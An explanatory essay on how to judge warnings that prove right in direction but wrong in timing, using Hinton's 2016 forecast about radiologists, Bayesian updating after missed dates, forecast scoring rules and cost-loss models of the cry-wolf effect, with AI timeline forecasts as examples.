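# Right direction, wrong date: early warnings, missed timing and credibility

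## A correct forecast with the wrong date

A forecast of an event usually contains two claims, one about what will happen and one about when, and these can fail separately. Someone may warn of a flood, a financial crash or a new technology by a certain date, and the event may come years after that date. In the meantime, people who heard the warning have to decide whether to keep believing the forecaster. Statisticians, psychologists, historians and emergency planners have studied parts of this problem. It also matters in AI safety, where researchers publish dated forecasts of machines that outperform people.

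One of the best-known dated forecasts about AI concerns radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, would do better than radiologists within five years. *Is the singularity near* gives a fuller transcription, in which Hinton explains that the software would "get a lot more experience" and adds that "it might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, objected.

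The forecast's five years ended in 2021 and its ten in late 2026. Over that decade the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, and employers had 7,469 radiology jobs open in May 2026. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, grew by 55% to more than 400 in the nine years after the forecast. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong on timing but not on direction.

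### What AI does in radiology in 2026

That verdict is partly correct. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine (2026). *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes how these tools detect abnormalities, measure tumors and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and how some draft a preliminary reading.

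A typical model looks for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of models to cover a day's work. Gans attributes this to a shortage of data, because a model needs very large numbers of correctly labeled images for each question, and for most questions nobody has them. Newer systems get around the shortage. *RADAR*, a model for abdominal CT scans, was trained on more than 400,000 examinations and the reports doctors had already written about them, so nobody had to label the images by hand. It covers 146 kinds of finding in 18 anatomical structures. When 26 radiologists used it, their sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities they caught) rose by about 10%.

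General-purpose AI models have improved quickly too. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built a test, Radiology's Last Exam, from complex cases that radiologists struggle with. In September 2025 qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model about 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51%, the lab reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

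The second version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, also scored confidence. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On plain accuracy the best model was almost level with the radiologists, and the models' main weakness was being confident in wrong answers. Because the lab chose hard cases, the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary scans. Still, by these results Hinton's claim about images was close to true at about the time his ten years ran out.

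### The direction claim and the timing claim

A forecast's *direction claim* is about what will happen, and its *timing claim* is about when. The timing claim can be a date, a range or a set of probabilities. Hinton's was five years, perhaps ten.

Hinton's forecast about the direction of change made two claims, that software would read medical images better than radiologists do and that the profession would shrink. He did not state the second explicitly, but his advice to stop training radiologists makes little sense without it, and he compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Gans similarly distinguishes Hinton's prediction, which lay within his expertise, from his advice, which depended on much that did not.

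Software that reads images came later than Hinton expected and is still improving, while the number of radiologists went up. So "wrong on timing, not on direction" fairly describes what he said about images but not what he implied about jobs.

Published grades of Hinton's forecast about radiologists differ because they cover different claims, and each is reasonable for its own claim. The *Geoffrey Hinton* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive, marks the forecast incorrect, with a due date of 2021, because the number of American radiologists has grown. Knowable Magazine calls Hinton prescient because radiologists now work with software that matches or exceeds them at some tasks.

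Better software did not mean fewer radiologists, because reading scans is only part of the job. According to a figure Gans cites, diagnosis takes about a third of a radiologist's time, and the rest goes on supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If reading takes a third of the time spent on each scan and software halves the reading time, each scan needs a sixth less labor, and one radiologist can handle 20% more scans. If cheaper and faster reading then leads doctors to order 25% more scans, the hospital needs about 4% more radiologists.

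Something like this seems to have happened. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and that the causes included AI tools that made imaging cheaper, an aging population and wider insurance coverage. Payment rules also protect the job, because Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programs, pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

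Hinton gave much the same explanation in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* in June 2026. He said that demand for scans is elastic, so cheaper reading produced more scans. He also admitted that he had not known enough about the work. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, made the same criticism of the forecasters in general in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, saying they "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

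### Terms for uncertain dates

A forecaster who is unsure of a date can give an *arrival distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible date of the event and to the event never happening. People often summarize the distribution with a single date, either the *median year* or the *modal year*. The median year is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the modal year is the single most likely year.

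The most likely year for an event (the modal year) can be far from the median year, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Suppose that at the end of 2016 a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in each coming year if it has not happened already. This conditional chance is called the *hazard*. The event then has a 10% chance of happening in 2017, 9% in 2018 (a tenth of the remaining 90%), 8.1% in 2019, and so on. The modal year is 2017, but the median year is 2023. If the forecaster also allows a 20% chance that the event is impossible, each year's probability falls by a fifth. The modal year is still 2017, but the median year moves to 2026.

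Even without that allowance, the event has about a one in four chance of not happening by the end of 2029. A listener who had heard only "most likely 2017" would call that a miss of more than a decade, but it shouldn't much surprise the forecaster. Hinton gave two dates and no probabilities, so nobody can work out how likely he thought it was that the arrival would come after 2026.

A *false alarm* is a warning whose event does not happen in the stated period. A warning of a spring flood is a false alarm even if the flood comes in autumn. The *cry-wolf effect* is a fall in response to later warnings caused by earlier false alarms, whether or not anyone lied. *Credibility* is how much a warner's word changes what a listener believes or does. It depends on the listener as much as the warner, and an accurate forecaster may have little of it.

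*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the event. Radiology shows how an error in lead time can do harm. An American radiologist trains for ten or eleven years after college: four in medical school, one in general medicine, four in a radiology residency and one or two in a fellowship. A student who began medical school in 2016 would have finished in 2026 or 2027, in the middle of a shortage. The resident who set out this timetable in The New Republic (2024) knew at least a few people who had picked other careers because of predictions like Hinton's, and it was little comfort to them that he might have been right about the images.

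### Four states of a warning after its date

Once the date in a warning has passed, the warning is in one of four states.

| State | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived late | The event came, after the stated date | The event itself |
| Still possible | The event has not come, but it may | Signs that its causes are still building up |
| Prevented by action | People responded to the warning and stopped the event | A record of what they did, and good reason to think the event would otherwise have come |
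| Wrong | The event has not come and is not going to | Failure of the supposed cause, or a very long absence |

When a forecast's date passes without the event, that alone doesn't show whether the warning was early or wrong. This lets forecasters describe a failed warning as early, and lets critics dismiss one that may still come true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years scoring the predictions of political experts, found "off on timing" to be one of their standard defenses after a failure, according to a summary of his work by CXO Advisory. A missed date does count against the forecast, by an amount that depends on the probabilities the forecaster first gave to different dates.

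When an event is prevented, observers also see nothing happen, but prevention usually leaves other traces, such as repairs, new rules or spending. Nobody prevented AI from reading scans. If anything, the Mayo Clinic's response to the 2016 forecast sped up the use of AI. Its radiology department set up a group to study the technology, and by 2025 it had a team of 40 people building AI tools.

### Three tests for "only the timing was off"

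A forecaster who says that only the timing was off is claiming that the warning was not wrong, because the event came late or could still happen. Listeners can partly check this claim without waiting for the event.

One test is whether the forecaster defined the event before the date passed. Otherwise he can narrow the definition afterward to fit what happened. Hinton does not do well on this test. "Do better than radiologists" could mean better at spotting a tumor or better at the whole job, and only nine years after the remark did he say that he had meant just image analysis. Before then, a commenter in an online thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, took it to mean that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, legal requirements aside. The thread also includes an objection that radiology is mostly not a matter of looking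 at pictures.

If the forecaster named a cause, that cause should also be visibly producing part of the predicted effect, even if slowly. Hinton's claim about images passes this test. He expected software to improve by seeing more examples than a doctor can, and the broad models of 2026 improved that way once their developers found a way to use hundreds of thousands of existing reports. The shrinkage claim fails because cheaper reading was supposed to reduce the need for radiologists, but so far it has come with more scans and more radiologists to read them.

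The last test is whether a forecaster who lets the date slip can name a later one at which he would give up the claim. Without such a date, he can always excuse a miss as a matter of timing. The New Republic's resident complained that predictions of this kind "can always be updated". Hinton's dates have moved. In 2023, by the resident's account, Hinton expected software to match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, between 2033 and 2038. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he admitted underestimating the time by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years, counted from 2016, gives about 2031.

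Hinton changed the predicted event as well as the date. In 2025 he expected that within a few years a radiologist and AI together would interpret most images, a much weaker claim than the one he made in 2016. By June 2026 he was again predicting that AI would do nearly all the reading "in the end", without giving a year. His claim about images can pass this test only if he accepts 2038, or some other year, as final. He no longer makes a testable forecast about jobs. When the interviewer asked whether there would be fewer radiologists than today, he said he did not know for sure.

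## What a missed date shows about a forecast

Unlike Hinton, some forecasters attach probabilities to their dates. A short calculation then shows how much a missed date should count against the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of ever happening and thinks that, if it happens, it is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years. Out of 100 possible futures, the event comes in 80, 8 for each year, and never comes in the other 20. If five years pass without it, that rules out the 40 futures in which it would have come by then and leaves 60. The event still comes in 40 of those 60, so the chance that it ever happens has dropped from 80% to 67%.

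This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let p be the original chance that the event ever comes, and let S be the chance that it comes later than today if it comes at all. The futures in which the event is still ahead have a total probability of pS, and the futures in which it never comes have 1 − p. The new chance that it ever comes is therefore

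pS / (pS + 1 − p)

With p at 0.8 and S at 0.5, the probability that the event will still come is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. The rule is simpler in odds, because the starting odds are multiplied by S. The forecaster began with odds of 4 to 1 that the event would come, and five quiet years halved them to 2 to 1.

S drops below 1 once any of the forecaster's possible dates has passed. A missed date therefore counts against the direction claim as well as the timing claim, even if the forecaster said from the start that the event might be late. The only exception is a forecaster who was certain the event would come, because no delay can lower a probability of 100%.

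The drop is larger when more of the possible dates have passed. If the same forecaster had put 90% of the dates within the first five years, S would now be 0.1 and the chance of the event ever coming would be 29%. The table compares four forecasts that all start with an 80% chance that the event comes.

| Dates, if the event comes | S after five quiet years | Chance it ever comes, before and after | Chance it comes in the next year, before and after |
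|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 40 years | 0.88 | 80%, 78% | 2.0%, 2.2% |
| A 10% hazard every year, with no end date | 0.59 | 80%, 70% | 8%, 7% |
| Evenly over ten years | 0.50 | 80%, 67% | 8%, 13% |
| 90% in the first five years, the rest in the next five | 0.10 | 80%, 29% | 14%, 6% |

The forecast with a constant 10% hazard has a modal year of 2017 and a median year of 2026. If 2017 passes without the event, the chance that it ever comes falls only from 80% to 78%. If 2026 also passes without it, the chance falls to 58%. A listener who knows only one year therefore needs to know whether it is the mode or the median.

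The same holds for real forecasts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes when Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of early dates, expects AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he thinks there is only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median year is 2030, and he puts about 10% on dates more than 25 years away. Even if all of that 10% stood for "never", reaching the end of 2028 without such AI would lower his chance of it ever arriving only from 90% to 86%. Ord expects the public to be harsher, because most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

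An 80% chance that an event will ever happen is also a realistic forecast. In 2023, some members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) ever arrives at between 80% and 90%. They allowed for the possibility that some other catastrophe would come first.

Medical statisticians use the same formula for patients who may be cured. *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* (Cipriani, Alfò and Signorelli, 2026) uses it to estimate the chance that a patient who has not yet relapsed is still at risk. The longer the patient goes without a relapse, the more likely they are never to have one.

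### The hope function

In the forecast spread evenly over ten years, as years pass without the event, the chance that it ever comes goes down while the chance that it comes next year goes up. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) studies this pattern with a puzzle about a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put the letter in one of a desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that he left it somewhere else. Someone opens the drawers one at a time.

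| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Falk and colleagues call these two chances the long-term and short-term hope functions. An example with ten equally likely places, eight drawers and two places outside the desk, shows why they move in opposite directions. Opening an empty drawer rules out one place, so each remaining place becomes more likely. The two outside places are never ruled out, so they make up a growing share of those that remain.

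Waiting works the same way. The geneticist Raphael Falk expected a phone call from his dean between 10 and 11 one morning while he was examining fruit flies. He put them to sleep with ether, one bottle at a time, and if he left to answer the phone, they would wake up and escape. By half past ten he thought it less likely that the dean would call at all, yet he was more nervous about starting each new bottle, and he was right to feel both. Someone who has waited several years for a flood or a crash can likewise have good reason to doubt the warning more and to be more alert next year.

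The short-term chance does not always rise. It rises in the desk example because the searcher needs to open each drawer only once. Falk and colleagues also considered an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has tried and may open the same one again. For her, both chances fall with every failure. In the table of forecasts, the yearly chance likewise rises from 8% to 13% when the dates run evenly over ten years but falls from 8% to 7% when the hazard is constant.

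Whether "it must be close by now" is a good argument therefore depends on why the event is late. A flood that has to follow the snowmelt is like the drawers, because the snow can melt in only so many weeks. A lucky discovery that could happen in any year is like the forgetful search, so a quiet decade is no reason to think it is near. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies the second kind of reasoning to software that searches old records for a missing detail, such as the specification for a purchase. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, until the software does better to ask a person.

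People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 high-school and college students in Massachusetts versions of the desk puzzle and of a matching puzzle about a late-night bus that may have stopped running. For each story, the students saw either the long-term or the short-term question. Thirty-five realized that the long-term chance falls and 27 that the short-term chance rises, but only 12 got both directions right. Nobody worked out a full set of correct numbers.

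Two mistakes accounted for about two thirds of the answers. In 43 of the 122, the student left the long-term chance unchanged. One wrote that the probability was 80%, "and that's it!" Someone who reasoned this way about a forecast would never trust it any less, however many years went by. In another 38, the student kept the chance for each drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 points for every empty one. That gives 10% after seven empty drawers, when the correct answer is 33%, so someone who reasoned this way would give up on a late event too soon.

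The students did better when they could see where else the letter might be. Falk and colleagues redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and a third of a new group of 54 students then answered correctly. But none of the 54 solved the bus puzzle that came next, and neither did any of 109 students in a second survey, although 68 of those had just solved the matching desk question. A waiting problem, such as a late forecast, has no locked drawers to look at. Because these puzzles stated the probabilities, they don't show how people revise their trust in real forecasters.

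### Other evidence besides the quiet years

The formula counts only the absence of the event as evidence, but other evidence can arrive during the wait and outweigh it. Suppose the forecaster whose odds were 4 to 1 at first and 2 to 1 after five years without the event also learns that its presumed cause grew stronger in those years, and that this was three times as likely if the event was coming as if it was not. The odds rise from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1. The chance that the event ever comes is now 86%, higher than the 80% at the start, even though the missed date lowered it.

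Defenders of a late forecast usually point to growth in the cause when they say that events are moving their way. Hinton's claim about medical images is a fair example, since the software has improved so much. But growth in the cause is evidence for the event only if that growth was less likely in a world where the event never comes, so the forecaster has to say which signs would have counted against the event.

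The years that have passed without advanced AI reveal little on their own about when it will arrive. An editor's note in the online transcript of Falk and colleagues quotes a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They imagined that flipping a coin with an unknown bias determines each year whether AI arrives, and asked what 56 years without AI showed about the bias. A coin with a 10% chance of producing AI each year would have had only a 0.3% chance of going that long without it, so they could nearly rule it out. But they could hardly distinguish a coin that would take 200 years on average from one that would take two million.

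Tom Davidson used a more careful version of this method in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He counted from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field, and considered only the failure to build AGI so far and the growth in inputs such as researchers and computing power. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains how he multiplied together the chance of failure in each year, given failure in all earlier years, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Unlike Davidson, Ord considered what AI systems could do, and in March 2026 he gave a median year of 2038 for a comparable event, AI that transforms the world.

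### Comparing a warner with a skeptic

A listener may also want to know which forecaster to believe next time. This requires comparing at least two forecasters, because a quiet period counts against one only to the extent that another gave it a higher probability.

If a skeptic gives an event a 1% chance of happening by a certain date and a warner gives it 20%, the skeptic gives a 99% chance that it won't happen by then and the warner gives 80%. If the date passes without the event, the warner's credibility relative to the skeptic's falls to 0.80/0.99, or about 81%, of what it was. A warner who had said 90% gave only a 10% chance to this outcome, so their relative credibility falls to 0.10/0.99, or about 10%, of what it was.

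Suppose a listener at first thought the skeptic and the warner equally likely to have the right probability. After the missed date, the listener should give a warner who said 20% a 45% chance of being the better guide, and a warner who said 90% a 9% chance. Hinton called his forecast "completely obvious". If he meant a 90% chance within five years, then by the end of 2021 the odds that he was a better guide than such a skeptic had fallen by about nine tenths.

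Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that it can compare any probabilistic forecasts, including ones that do not come from a statistical model.

Betting markets can produce the same ratio with money. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) considers bettors who follow the Kelly rule, staking a share of their wealth that depends on how far their probability is from the market price. Suppose the warner and the skeptic each start with $100. The price settles at the average of their probabilities, 10.5%. If the event does not happen, the 20% warner ends up with about $89 and the skeptic with $111, a ratio of about 0.81. The 90% warner would end up with about $18 and the skeptic with $182.

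A moderate warner gains much more when the event happens than they lose when it doesn't. If it happens, the standing of someone who gave it a 20% chance rises twentyfold against a skeptic who gave it 1%. If both repeat their forecasts through eleven quiet periods, the 20% warner loses about as much as a 90% warner loses in one, and an arrival in the twelfth would more than make up for it. The 90% warner's standing rises ninetyfold with an arrival, but two quiet periods are enough to cancel that gain, compared with about fourteen for the 20% warner.

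How much standing a warner loses after a missed date depends heavily on the skeptic they are compared with. A warner who had said 20% would keep 94% of their standing relative to a skeptic who had said 15%, and it would take many quiet periods to tell the two apart. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years of March 2026, while Kokotajlo gives his event, which he defines differently, a 50% chance by 2030. If they meant the same event, five quiet years would leave Kokotajlo with about 63% of his standing relative to Ord, and an arrival would multiply it by 2.5. Neither result would settle which of them was the better forecaster.

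### Grading a date as yes or no

Judging many dated forecasts at once requires a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The simplest method is to check, for each year, whether the forecaster predicted the event and whether it happened.

Suppose a forecaster says in 2026 that an event will come in 2030, and it comes in 2032. The grader records two errors, a false alarm for 2030 and a miss for 2032. Someone who said the event would never come gets only one error, the miss in 2032. Forecasts of 2027 and 2031 would also get two errors each, so a closer date doesn't improve the score.

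Weather forecasters call this the *double penalty*. It became a problem for them when computer models grew detailed enough to predict individual patches of rain, which the models often put in slightly the wrong place. Goeber and Wilson's *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?* illustrates it with a map of nine squares, with heavy rain falling in one. A detailed forecast puts the heavy rain in a neighboring square and gets a miss and a false alarm. A blurred forecast spreads light rain over four squares, including the right one. If the grader counts any rain, the blurred forecast has a hit and three false alarms and scores better on a standard measure of skill. If the grader counts only heavy rain, the blurred forecast has one error, a miss, while the detailed forecast has two, even though the blurred forecast gave no sign that heavy rain was coming.

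The double penalty applies to time as well as space. In *Time-Window Approaches to Space-Weather Forecast Metrics*, Owens (2018) studied the speed of the solar wind, the stream of particles from the sun, over 655 hours in the autumn of 2006. The wind sped up sharply three times. A computer model, which Owens had adjusted afterward to fit better, reproduced all three episodes at about the right strength but a day or two off. He counted every hour above 500 kilometers per second as an event. The model had 124 misses and 109 false alarms, 233 errors in all. A forecast that the wind would stay at its average speed of 432 kilometers per second had only 192 errors, all misses.

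Owens accepts that the errors are real but notes that many users will tolerate a small timing error if the general outlook is right. The flat forecast would be useless to them. *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification* adds that the usual scores also don't measure how far off target a forecast is, so a forecast that misses by less does not score better.

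Point-by-point grading also gives forecasters a bad incentive. Goeber and Wilson show that a modeler can reduce the average error by smoothing the forecast until it varies less than real weather. Someone graded on getting the exact year right can similarly avoid errors by never naming a date. Owens proposes grading the same forecast over windows of different lengths to find the length at which it becomes useful. For a dated warning, that would mean checking whether the event came within one year of the date, then three, then five.

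### Scores that give credit for being close

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) gives a forecast credit for being close to the true date. An arrival distribution gives, for each moment, a probability that the event has already happened. The true value is 0 until the event and 1 afterward. The CRPS squares the gap between the two and adds up the squares over time. The score is in years, and lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery describe this as adding up the Brier score, a common measure of squared error for yes/no forecasts, over every possible threshold. If the forecaster names a single date, the score is the distance between that date and the true one.

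Take three forecasts and a ten-year window, and suppose the event comes after exactly six years.

- One forecaster says that it will come after four years. From year four to year six she is certain that it has happened and she is wrong, so her gap is 1 for two years and her score is 2.0.
- Another says that it won't come. His gap is 1 from year six to year ten, and his score is 4.0.
- A third gives it an 80% chance, spread evenly over the ten years. Her probability that it has happened climbs by 8 points a year and reaches 48% just before the event. The squared gaps up to then add up to 0.46. Afterward her gap shrinks from 52% to 20%, which adds 0.55, and her score is about 1.0.

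| Forecast | Yes/no errors, event after six years | CRPS, event after six years | CRPS, no event in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four years | 2 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| It won't come | 1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 80% chance, evenly over ten years | 1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Under yes/no grading, the forecaster who named a date two years early does worst. Under the CRPS, she does twice as well as the one who denied that the event would come. The third forecaster never gives any year more than an even chance, so under yes/no grading she counts as having predicted nothing, but she gets credit under the CRPS for spreading her probability around the right time. If the event does not come, the forecaster who named a date scores worse than the one who gave a wide range, and the one who denied it would come scores perfectly.

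The window needs an end date, because otherwise a forecaster who gives "never" a 20% chance would be penalized slightly for every year after the event, without limit. The choice of end date affects the scores, so a grader who picks it after seeing the results can favor one side.

The CRPS is also a *proper* scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who widens the range to look safe, or narrows it to look bold, should expect a worse score.

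Not everyone agrees that a near miss deserves credit. Gneiting and Raftery cite the statistician José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gave to what actually happened should count. The *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of that probability, follows this principle. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their Bayes factor, so the comparison between warner and skeptic follows the same principle. Suppose two forecasters each gave 5% to 2032, but one put most of the rest on 2031 and the other put it on 2050. If the event comes in 2032, they earn the same logarithmic score. Atmospheric scientists objected and developed scores that give more credit for probability placed close to the actual outcome.

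The scientists' objection seems right for dated warnings, since a forecast of 2031 would have helped people prepare for an event in 2032 and a forecast of 2050 would not. The logarithmic score is still the natural choice for deciding whose probabilities to trust. Another way to give credit for closeness is to measure the speed of progress. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at about 70–90% of the pace predicted in the scenario AI 2027.

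None of these scores measures how useful a warning was. The CRPS gives a named date two years too early the same score as one two years too late, but only the early one would give a town time to build a flood wall.

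## When a warning is worth giving early

Weather forecasters use the *cost-loss rule* to weigh the cost of preparing for an event that may not happen against the loss from being unprepared if it does. If preparing costs C and would avoid a loss of L, people should prepare whenever the probability of the event is higher than C divided by L. For example, if sandbags cost $10,000 and would prevent $200,000 of flood damage, a town should lay them whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%.

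Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable, in which villagers ignore a shepherd boy after repeated false alarms and a real wolf then attacks the flock. They assume a response costs $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10) and an attack costs $600 (three sheep at $200), so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he shouted only when the chance was exactly 10%, nine in ten shouts would be false alarms. In the fable, the villagers stopped responding when about two in three shouts were false alarms.

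Worse disasters justify more false alarms. Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI, argues on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that if an attack does a hundred times as much harm as taking precautions against one that never comes, preventing it is worth up to ninety-nine false alarms. This is the cost-loss rule with a ratio of 1%, and the limit of ninety-nine applies to a warner who issues every warning at a 1% chance of attack.

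Grace also distinguishes lying from worrying aloud. The boy in the fable lied, but people now say "crying wolf" about anyone who voices a worry about something that turns out fine. Several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. She knew of nobody who had, but she thinks that rushing to say so concedes that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. She suspects that fear of this shame keeps people who see real risks from mentioning them.

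She does not want to excuse every alarmist, since someone who warns only of unlikely events can always say afterward that the events were unlikely. She proposes collecting many predictions from a person or movement and scoring them.

### What a false alarm costs the next warning

These calculations treat each warning separately, but a false alarm may make people less likely to heed the next one. Let *d* be the fraction by which a false alarm reduces that likelihood.

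Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100 and a warning costs 1. People heed a warning half the time, and avoid the whole loss when they do. A forecaster sees a 5% chance of a disaster now and expects to see a 50% chance of a different one later. Warning now avoids an average loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, for a net gain of 1.5.

The later warning would avoid 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 on average. Today's warning has a 95% chance of being a false alarm, which would reduce that 25 by the fraction d, so the expected reduction is 0.95 × 25 × d, or 23.75d. Warning now is worthwhile only if this is less than 1.5, so d has to be below about 6%.

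For each value of d, the table gives the lowest chance of disaster at which the forecaster should give a warning now.

| Credibility lost per false alarm (d) | Lowest chance worth a warning now | False alarms per disaster at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 49 |
| 5% | 4% | 22 |
| 10% | 7% | 14 |
| 20% | 11% | 8 |
| 50% | 22% | 4 |
| 100% | 35% | 2 |

If false alarms don't reduce credibility, the limit is 49 of them rather than Grace's 99, because people heed only half the warnings. The last row assumes that a warner gets only one chance, a belief Grace complains about. Even if that were true, the forecaster in this example should speak up at a 35% chance rather than wait to be sure.

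The size of d depends on how listeners remember the forecast. A listener who knows that the forecaster said 5% has little reason to trust her less when nothing happens. In the earlier comparison with a skeptic who said 1%, a quiet period would lower the forecaster's chance of being the better guide only from 50% to 49%. If people heed her in proportion to that chance, d is about 2%, and the early warning was worth giving. But if the listener remembers a flat prediction of disaster and treats it as a 90% forecast, the forecaster's chance falls to 9%, and d is about 82%.

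The value of an early warning depends heavily on whether listeners remember the probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers forget it. The boy announces a 5% chance, the villagers find no wolf, and they call him an alarmist whose probabilities are wrong. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found that flat recommendations were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than probabilities in a laboratory game.

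d also varies between false alarms. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, Mackie (2023) advises warning agencies that one false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened, but that repeated false alarms can. Measured effects of false alarms range from none to substantial.

### When listeners need more convincing

A forecaster who expects false alarms to make people less likely to respond can warn less often. Roulston and Smith add this effect to the cost-loss rule by assuming that more people respond when the forecaster warns only at high probabilities. In one version, preparing costs 1% of the loss it avoids, listeners are moderately impatient with false alarms, and forecasts of every probability are about equally common. If the forecaster warns at any chance above 1%, as the ordinary rule recommends, about 40% of people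 respond. If she waits until the chance reaches 30%, about 79% respond and the average loss falls by half, even though she gives no warning of many smaller risks.

Roulston and Smith suggest that this could explain why the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, required a 60% chance before issuing early warnings of severe weather. That is far above the cost-loss ratio for most storms. But when listeners are very impatient and the high-probability forecasts that would persuade them are rare, raising the threshold helps much less, cutting the average loss by less than 5%. Roulston and Smith recommend publishing only probabilities and letting users apply their own costs and losses.

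Listeners may also ignore warnings because preparing is a greater burden for them than for the warner. Suppose the shepherd wants help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, while the villagers, who have to leave their work, will come only if it is above 10%. On one day in ten he sees strong signs, which mean a 50% chance of a wolf, and on the other nine he sees faint signs, which mean 5%. If he shouts every day, a shout means a 9.5% chance on average, and the villagers stay at home even when the signs are strong. If he shouts only when the signs are strong, they come.

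*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) analyzes this conflict as a game between an authority that can order an evacuation and a person who can obey or stay. If the authority wants the person out even on weak evidence, but the person would leave only on strong evidence, the authority sometimes gives the order on weak evidence and the person obeys only some of the time. Both are acting rationally.

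Better detection solves the problem if it makes weak evidence a sign of real safety, because the authority then has no reason to act on weak evidence. Making orders more expensive for the authority can also restore the orders' credibility, but it wastes money. Rigos and colleagues also recommend announcing drills as drills, because people learn to doubt alarms that may be only drills.

### What the example leaves out

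The example with d leaves out the trust that a forecaster may lose by failing to warn people. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated a thousand years of floods in a community whose trust in its warning system rose after each correct warning and fell after each false alarm or missed flood. In one run, a string of false alarms around year 435 left people so distrustful that a flood in year 452 did extra damage despite a correct warning. Even when preparing cost nothing, the forecasters did best by avoiding very low thresholds for issuing a warning. The best threshold was higher if false alarms damaged trust more than missed floods did.

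The example leaves out the credibility a forecaster loses by staying silent before a disaster, but this omission is small because the disaster is unlikely. If an unannounced disaster destroyed all her credibility, she would lose 25, and at a 5% probability the expected loss is 1.25. Adding this to the 1.5 gained by warning raises the limit on d from about 6% to about 12%. Silence matters much more when the disaster is more likely.

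Early warnings also give people time for slow preparations. The example assumes that people who heed the later warning can still avoid the whole loss. If they have time to avoid only half of it, the later warning is worth 12.5 instead of 25, and the limit on d doubles to about 13%. The example also treats the two disasters as unrelated. If both warnings are about the same flood, a town that built a wall after the first warning already has it when the second comes.

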